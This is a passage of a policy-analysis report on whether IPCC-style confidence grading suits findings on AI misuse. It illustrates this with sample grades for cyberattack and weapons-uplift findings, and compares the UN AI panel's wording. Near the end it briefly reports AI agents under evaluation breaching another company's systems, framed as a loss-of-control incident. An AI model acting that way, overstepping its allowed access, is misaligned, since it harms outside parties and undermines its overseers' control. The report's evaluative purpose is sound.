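A proper test would compare past findings with what happened later. If 95 of every 100 findings graded "likely" proved correct, the authors could have used a stronger term, but their grades would still have been technically right because "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%. Because authors can be proved wrong for overstating their certainty but almost never for understating it, they have a reason to be cautious even without political pressure.

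Janzwood found that low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters of the special reports but nearly disappeared from the summaries. Space is short, and authors expect governments to object to uncertain findings. One author imagined them saying, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." A summary can therefore word each finding cautiously and still make the field look more certain than it is, because the least certain findings are missing.

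### What readers understand by "likely"

Fixed meanings help only if readers know them, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Kause and colleagues review experiments in which Budescu, Harris and their respective colleagues asked members of the public in several countries to turn the IPCC's likelihood terms into numbers. The answers suggest that a phrase like "very likely" is difficult to standardise unless its numerical range appears next to it.

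Other studies in the same review help to explain why. People disagree more about the meaning of "likely" than of "unlikely", and more when a term appears in a sentence than when it appears alone, probably because they bring their existing beliefs about the subject. Their estimates also tend towards the middle of the scale. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will allow for a 30% chance that the finding is wrong, when the authors meant 10% at most.

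The obvious remedy is to print the numbers every time, as in "very likely (90–100%)". Kause and colleagues and Herrando-Pérez and colleagues both recommend this. It would help specialists too, because Kause and colleagues, in making the recommendation, mistakenly gave the range for "very likely" as 66–100%, which is the range for "likely".

Printing the numbers would make the prose even denser, and critics already find it hard to read. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues quote a passage on temperatures at the end of this century that contains nine grades of likelihood or confidence in three sentences. *Uncertainty* describes the specialised style as a barrier to people outside environmental ministries. Grading fewer statements would partly solve the problem, since authors only have to grade key findings, but the trend has been to grade more.

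### Evidence about people and policies

The best-known examples of calibrated language come from physical science, where researchers can run a model many times and compare it with long records. Much of the evidence in Working Groups II and III instead concerns whether a policy cut emissions, how farmers respond to drought or whether climate change contributes to conflict. This is closer to the evidence on AI misuse, which also concerns people who change their behaviour as circumstances change, and which often comes from short, incomplete records.

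Working Groups II and III rely on the qualitative terms. The special reports of 2018 and 2019 drew more of their experienced authors from Working Group II than from either of the other groups, and likelihood terms were rare in their summaries. In the report on 1.5°C, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms, and 42% of the report's Working Group I authors had worked on that chapter. A mitigation author told Janzwood that much of the material on social impacts and gender isn't numerical, so terms for evidence, agreement and confidence suit it better.

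Some social scientists object even to the confidence language. One respondent to Kause and colleagues complained of being "shoehorned" into it when writing about values and human behaviour. Another asked: "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Some disagreements are about which framework to use, and a grade for a single finding can't express that. *Uncertainty* adds that the system can marginalize whole disciplines. If a key finding must have a grade, authors may leave out small, detailed studies that are hard to grade.

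Under the rules, a team can report "limited evidence, high agreement" without giving a number, and it can set out competing explanations in the traceable account. But the rules don't supply a standard for judging the evidence. They don't specify how many policy evaluations make the evidence "medium", or how much a flawed comparison group should count against a study.

Scartozzi (2022), in *How Robust is the Evidence on Climate Security*, used language-processing software to track the confidence levels in Working Group II's findings on climate and security, and concluded that more research does not automatically lead to more confidence. One would expect this if new studies reveal complications as often as they settle questions.

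### Proposals for the seventh assessment

The 2010 note is still in use. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for a workshop in Reading in February 2026, cites it as the source for confidence statements in the current cycle. Part of the workshop's task was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. A systematic review searches the literature by a method set out in advance and applies the same quality checks to every study. IPCC describes the recommendations as material for authors, officials and the Panel to consider, so they don't change the rules by themselves.

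The background paper, which the Panel has not endorsed, suggests borrowing from GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate a body of evidence. GRADE has five main tests:

- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency between their results
- indirectness, when the studies measured something other than what the reader wants to know
- imprecision, when the estimates have wide margins of error
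- publication bias, when some results are less likely to appear in print

These would clarify why a team called its evidence limited. The IPCC paper presents GRADE as a complement to the existing scales, not a replacement.

Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, make a more detailed proposal in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They argue that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement where a transparent, repeatable process would be better. Their framework covers quantitative studies of policies already in force, which matter most to Working Groups II and III. IPCC authors would base their confidence on systematic reviews where these exist and follow intermediate steps where they don't. In an earlier abstract, *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC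 reports*, Miersch and Minx had concluded that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards of health science.

The background paper rules out leaving the grading to AI. One reason it gives is that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident, though that may soon change. A more lasting reason is that governments need to know who is answerable for a judgement.

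A new scale would now come late for this cycle. Working Group I's authors met in Tanzania in November 2026 to go through outside experts' comments on their first full draft (Davies, *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*, 2026). In early December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off talks on when the reports will come out (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

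## Whether a formal scale would suit findings on AI misuse

One way to judge whether the IPCC's procedure would suit the Report is to apply it to findings the Report has already published, such as the three below from the 2026 edition. The grades are illustrative, and Bengio and colleagues neither assigned nor endorsed them. They rest on evidence from before the edition's December 2025 cut-off, except where the text mentions later results.

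### Three findings, graded

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | What a second careful grader could choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some state-linked attackers use AI in cyber operations | Medium | High | High | Robust evidence, very high confidence |
| AI has raised the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks | Limited | Low | None | Medium agreement and low confidence, for the number of attacks only |
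| AI substantially helps novices on weapons-related proxy tasks | Limited | Low | None | Medium agreement and low confidence, for recent models only |

"State-linked attackers use AI" could mean that a few groups have tried it or that most groups depend on it. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to make a finding general enough to reflect the evidence, but not so general that it loses its meaning. The evidence here supports saying that some state-linked attackers use AI.

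The evidence that attackers use AI consists of reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on their own customers. These reports are first-hand and consistent, but outsiders can't check them, so rating the evidence "medium" seems fair. Agreement is high because critics of Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure mostly disputed how much the model had done, not whether attackers use AI at all.

Another grader could call the evidence robust, arguing that the three companies are independent lines of evidence. The first grader could reply that all three lines are of the same type, and that the companies may have relied on the same outside research when they attributed the activity to states. The two grades are one level apart, which matters little to a policymaker. But the edition's executive summary states the finding as fact, which the IPCC's rules allow only when the evidence is overwhelming.

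An IPCC team would probably first split a finding on the scale and severity of AI-enabled cyberattacks in two, because the number of attacks could rise while the damage from each one falls. The evidence for both parts is mostly threat intelligence and security firms' counts, which don't separate AI's effect from better detection or a general growth in crime. Experts also disagree about whether AI has changed what attackers can do or has only made hacking more convenient. The team would therefore report only two grades, limited evidence and low agreement.

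The second grader could point out that the IPCC counts theory and understanding of mechanisms as evidence. AI makes some attacks cheaper, and people tend to do more of something when it gets cheaper. Many experts who disagree about the size of the effect might agree on its direction, and the IPCC lets authors assign confidence when they know only the direction. That would justify low confidence that AI has raised the number of attacks. The argument is weaker for severity, since the extra attacks could be small.

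The IPCC's rules don't settle this dispute. Mastrandrea and colleagues give specific instructions for six of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. For the other three (limited evidence with medium agreement, medium evidence with low agreement, and medium evidence with medium agreement), they say only that authors can't necessarily assign a level of confidence. Many findings on AI misuse would probably fall into these three combinations.

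**Help for novices.** Grading this finding requires a definition of "substantially". If it means at least doubling a novice's score or chance of success, there was limited evidence with low agreement as of December 2025. The main support was Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which had very small groups and no significance test, and earlier trials of other models had found little or no effect.

Another grader might leave out the trials of models from 2023 and 2024 because hardly anyone still uses those models. The remaining results mostly agree, so the rating for agreement rises to medium. But this excludes most of the contrary evidence and makes the grade rely heavily on one company's test of its own product. Both approaches are defensible, and the choice between them affects the grade more than any detail of the trials.

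Later results would let a grader split this finding too, which would be more useful than the single word "mixed". For answering biology questions at a computer, medium confidence in a substantial benefit now seems reasonable. For laboratory work, the Active Site trial is consistent with anything from a negative effect to a doubling, so confidence would be low at best. For written plans, Anthropic's and Amazon's results in biology conflict, and a careful team might not assign a confidence level.

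Agreement was harder to grade than evidence for all three findings. Bengio and colleagues rarely indicate how many experts hold a view, so a grader has to guess. The chair could reduce the guesswork by asking the edition's 100 or so experts to rate each key finding privately and then publishing the spread of ratings.

### What a scale would add

With a formal scale, readers could compare findings more easily. The 2026 edition calls the effect of AI on cyberattacks "uncertain" and the evidence on biological uplift "mixed", which sound like different situations, but in the illustration both are rated as having limited evidence and low agreement. Someone deciding where to fund research would want to know that the two findings are about equally weak.

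A scale would also make changes between editions easier to see. If, in February 2026, the authors had graded the evidence on the number of AI-enabled attacks, and had graded it again after the British, Japanese and American warnings that autumn, the grade might have gone from limited to medium. Readers could then tell that the evidence had changed and not only the phrasing. For this to work, the authors would need a list of standing findings, with fixed wording, to regrade in each edition. Grades could not have made the key points on cyberattacks in the first two editions comparable, because those points covered different subjects.

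A formal scale would not prevent selective quotation, because anyone quoting a statement can leave out its grade. A security firm can quote the 2026 edition's statement that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, and a lobbyist against regulation can quote its statement that the overall effect is uncertain. But authors who had to grade both statements would probably notice the tension between them before publication and either reconcile them or drop one.

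The IPCC's guidance also covers framing, which matters a great deal for findings on misuse. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both figures. A report on AI misuse would similarly pair "developers could not rule out that the model helps novices" with "testing did not establish that it does". In the 2026 edition, the box on developers' decisions includes both statements for Anthropic's model, but the executive summary includes only the first.

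Consistent labels also help researchers. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) uses a dataset of IPCC statements, each labeled with the confidence level its authors assigned. Researchers could use a similar dataset from the Report to check in a few years whether its high-confidence findings had held up better than its low-confidence ones. They can't do this now because they don't know how confident the Report's authors were in each finding.

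### Do the objections hold?

**The evidence ages within months.** Climate scientists can add this year's temperatures to a record that goes back more than a century, but a trial of a 2024 chatbot is weak evidence about a 2026 one. Evidence on AI therefore accumulates much more slowly than the number of studies suggests. Grades can still be used, because they can carry a date and name the models they cover, and ungraded findings go out of date just as fast. If the evidence on current models is always limited, readers should know that.

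The authors might also revise their judgments too little, since a published "low confidence" is easier to anchor on than a paragraph of prose. The Report's short updates would be a good place to regrade the few findings that had changed most.

Criminals can change their methods when a company blocks an account or publishes how it caught them, whereas the climate doesn't change in response to IPCC reports. A probability for next year's attacks could therefore be wrong even if the analysis of this year's was excellent. This is a good argument against using the likelihood scale to forecast misuse, but a much weaker one against grading findings about what has already happened, such as the three above. For quantities that could rise or fall, the IPCC's guidance also has an option to describe the conditions for each direction and give no confidence level. For cyberattacks, those conditions might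 include how quickly defenders repair the flaws that AI finds.

**Much of the data is secret.** This is the most damaging objection, because every IPCC grade needs a traceable account of the evidence behind it. Authors can't describe withheld or classified evidence that they haven't seen. Some of what they have seen should also stay out of the report, because a detailed explanation of why confidence had risen from low to high could help an attacker.

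The terms for evidence would still work, but they would need a qualification. "Limited evidence" would mean limited public evidence, and a reader could easily take it to mean that there was little to find. The report could add a standard note wherever relevant results are known to exist but are unavailable. This would improve on the current prose, which has the same problem and mentions it mostly in a separate box.

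**There are too few independent studies.** On the IPCC's scale, such evidence is called "limited", and a large share of the findings on misuse might get that label. A randomised trial with 153 people and an unexplained figure in a company's report could both count as limited evidence, although the trial deserves far more trust. With only three levels, the scale may not separate the cases that readers most need to tell apart.

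Small fields also make agreement less informative. If the same few dozen people run the trials, advise the companies and review the Report, their agreement could reflect shared assumptions. IPCC authors have this problem in some subjects too, but they can usually draw on more research groups.

The IPCC's terms for evidence, agreement and confidence don't involve probabilities, which are often what people have in mind when they object that formal grades would be falsely precise. An AI report could adopt those terms and leave out the likelihood scale almost entirely.

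The Report is arguably more exposed to this objection as it stands, because it does not define "very likely". An IPCC author would read the phrase as at least 90%, while the analytic standards of the US intelligence agencies define it as roughly 80% to 95%. The Report's table of cyber threats also quotes US intelligence, so it contains both a phrase with a defined meaning and one without, and does not distinguish them.

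A subtler kind of false precision would remain. "Medium evidence, high agreement" looks like the output of a procedure, even though two careful people can disagree about whether it is the right grade, as the illustration shows. Publishing both grades where they differ would make the text slightly messier but more honest.

A minister who reads "low confidence that AI helps novices build weapons" may conclude there is nothing to worry about. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that authors can word a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers, and that each choice changes what the reader learns. One remedy is to grade the opposite claim as well. On the evidence of December 2025, "AI does not substantially help novices on these tasks" would also have been graded as having limited evidence and low agreement. A reader who saw both grades would understand that the question was open.

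These objections count heavily against likelihood terms but only moderately against the rest of a formal scale. Grades for evidence and agreement would suit most findings on misuse, provided that the authors date the grades and give reasons for them. The work would be manageable if they graded only key findings. The cyber and biology sections of the 2026 edition have five key points each, although the authors would have to split some of them. The first key point on cyberattacks, for example, contains one claim about capability, one about use and one about effects.

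### How the UN Panel handles certainty

The UN Panel, which has 40 members appointed by the General Assembly, faced the same choice in its first report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting evidence, consensus and disagreements. In a short statement of method, the Panel says that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that no member has to endorse every point. The Panel also promises balance, which it defines as evaluating data without undue optimism or pessimism. The main text defines no terms for confidence or likelihood.

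A reader therefore learns that most members accept most of the report, but not which findings they disagreed about. An IPCC grade for agreement would be more informative because it applies to a single finding.

The Panel's security findings use the same kind of wording as the Report's. AI "can enable harmful operations", and advanced abilities "may allow" novices to misuse it for fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology. Most of the detail concerns demonstrated capability. For example, the best score on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. AI also helped raise security fixes in Mozilla's Firefox browser from a baseline of 20 to 30 a month to 423 in April 2026. The Panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but its own figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%. Neither result is evidence of how much harm attackers have done with AI, and the Firefox example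 concerns defence.

The Panel, whose mandate excludes military uses, lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the misuse of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors. This list works as a crude scale with two levels. But the areas are only examples, so a reader can't assume that the Panel is confident about everything else, such as cyberattacks.

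Grades could have made the Panel's entry on chemical and biological misuse more informative. The Panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, and that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The entry cites no studies. Five months earlier, the Report had called the evidence on uplift mixed, and the Active Site trial had since found no significant benefit on its main measure. The Panel's two claims probably deserve very different grades, and an IPCC team would have had to grade each one separately.

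According to Xinhua, Bengio said at the launch that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, including through malicious users. That is true, but it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in three or one in a million, so readers can't judge the likelihood from it.

The Panel and the Report also overlap too much for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the Report, which the Panel cites repeatedly.

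In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was not misuse, but the brief's structure would suit findings on misuse. The brief separates what the incident shows from possible future developments. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat uncertainty about this as evidence that AI will stay controllable. An account of an AI-assisted attack could likewise have one section establishing what the attackers did and another discussing what they might do with better models, each with its own grade.

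The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could still adopt defined terms. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

### Methods from medicine, intelligence and engineering

GRADE, the medical system for rating evidence, would help most with uplift studies. It has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Raters then lower the rating if the evidence does badly on any of GRADE's five tests, or occasionally raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

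The main result of the Active Site trial would start with a rating of high. Because its interval is so wide, a rater might lower it two levels for imprecision, to low. If the question is about the models of late 2026 rather than those of mid-2025, the evidence is also indirect, and the rating would drop to very low. Unlike the label "limited evidence", these steps show a reader that the weaknesses are the small number of successes and the age of the models, not the way the trial was run.

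GRADE would be less useful for records of actual misuse. Counts of attacks would start as low-certainty evidence and probably drop to very low, because they have no comparison group. That rating would be reasonable for the question of whether AI has increased attacks, but it would add little to calling the answer "uncertain". GRADE also isn't designed for a claim such as "some state-linked groups use AI", because it rates estimates of an effect.

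Intelligence agencies have more experience with claims of that sort. Under a system that NATO countries use, analysts rate the reliability of each item's source from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. The two ratings can differ, since a reliable source can pass on a doubtful claim. US standards also require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, and not to state their confidence in a judgement in the same sentence as its likelihood.

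Grading sources by letter and claims by number would be more informative than the Report's asterisk. For example, all the claims in Anthropic's disclosure of November 2025 would get the same letter because they share a source. But the claim that attackers used Claude deserves a better number than the claim that AI did 80–90% of the work, because Anthropic could observe the first directly and had to estimate the second. Analysts can also grade a secret source without revealing it, which would partly answer the objection about classified data.

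But the letter would often be hard to assign, because reliability depends on a track record and outsiders rarely find out whether an AI company's account of an attack was right. Many company reports might have to get an F, which means the analyst cannot judge the source's reliability. Readers of an intelligence assessment also usually have to trust the analyst, whereas a scientific report should let its readers check the judgment.

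Engineers sometimes argue that a system is safe with a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports smaller claims and these support a main claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a method for measuring confidence in such arguments on a safety case about cyber misuse. The main claim of that case is that deploying an AI system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk. It is supported by the claims that the system would give attackers no extra help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

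Barrett and colleagues took a small part of this argument that had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they would need 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each component, they could be only 48% confident in the conclusion. The calculation assumes that the components are independent, and separate arguments for the same conclusion would make the target easier to reach. Even so, they think such high confidence in judgements about future events would be very hard to reach.

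This arithmetic is a reason to be wary of putting a single probability on a misuse risk. An estimate of the danger from AI-assisted biological attacks, for example, depends on whether models give good advice, whether novices can follow it, whether they can get materials, and whether anyone wants to try. Moderate doubt about each makes the final number nearly useless, so reporting the doubts separately is more informative.

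Safety cases would be most useful for the announcements in which developers "could not rule out" that a model helps novices. Barrett and colleagues ask for a list of "defeaters", specific doubts that could undermine the argument, and want people outside the company to look for them too. A reader could then tell whether a company had added safeguards because its trial was too small, because its model had done alarmingly well, or because nobody had tested the model properly.
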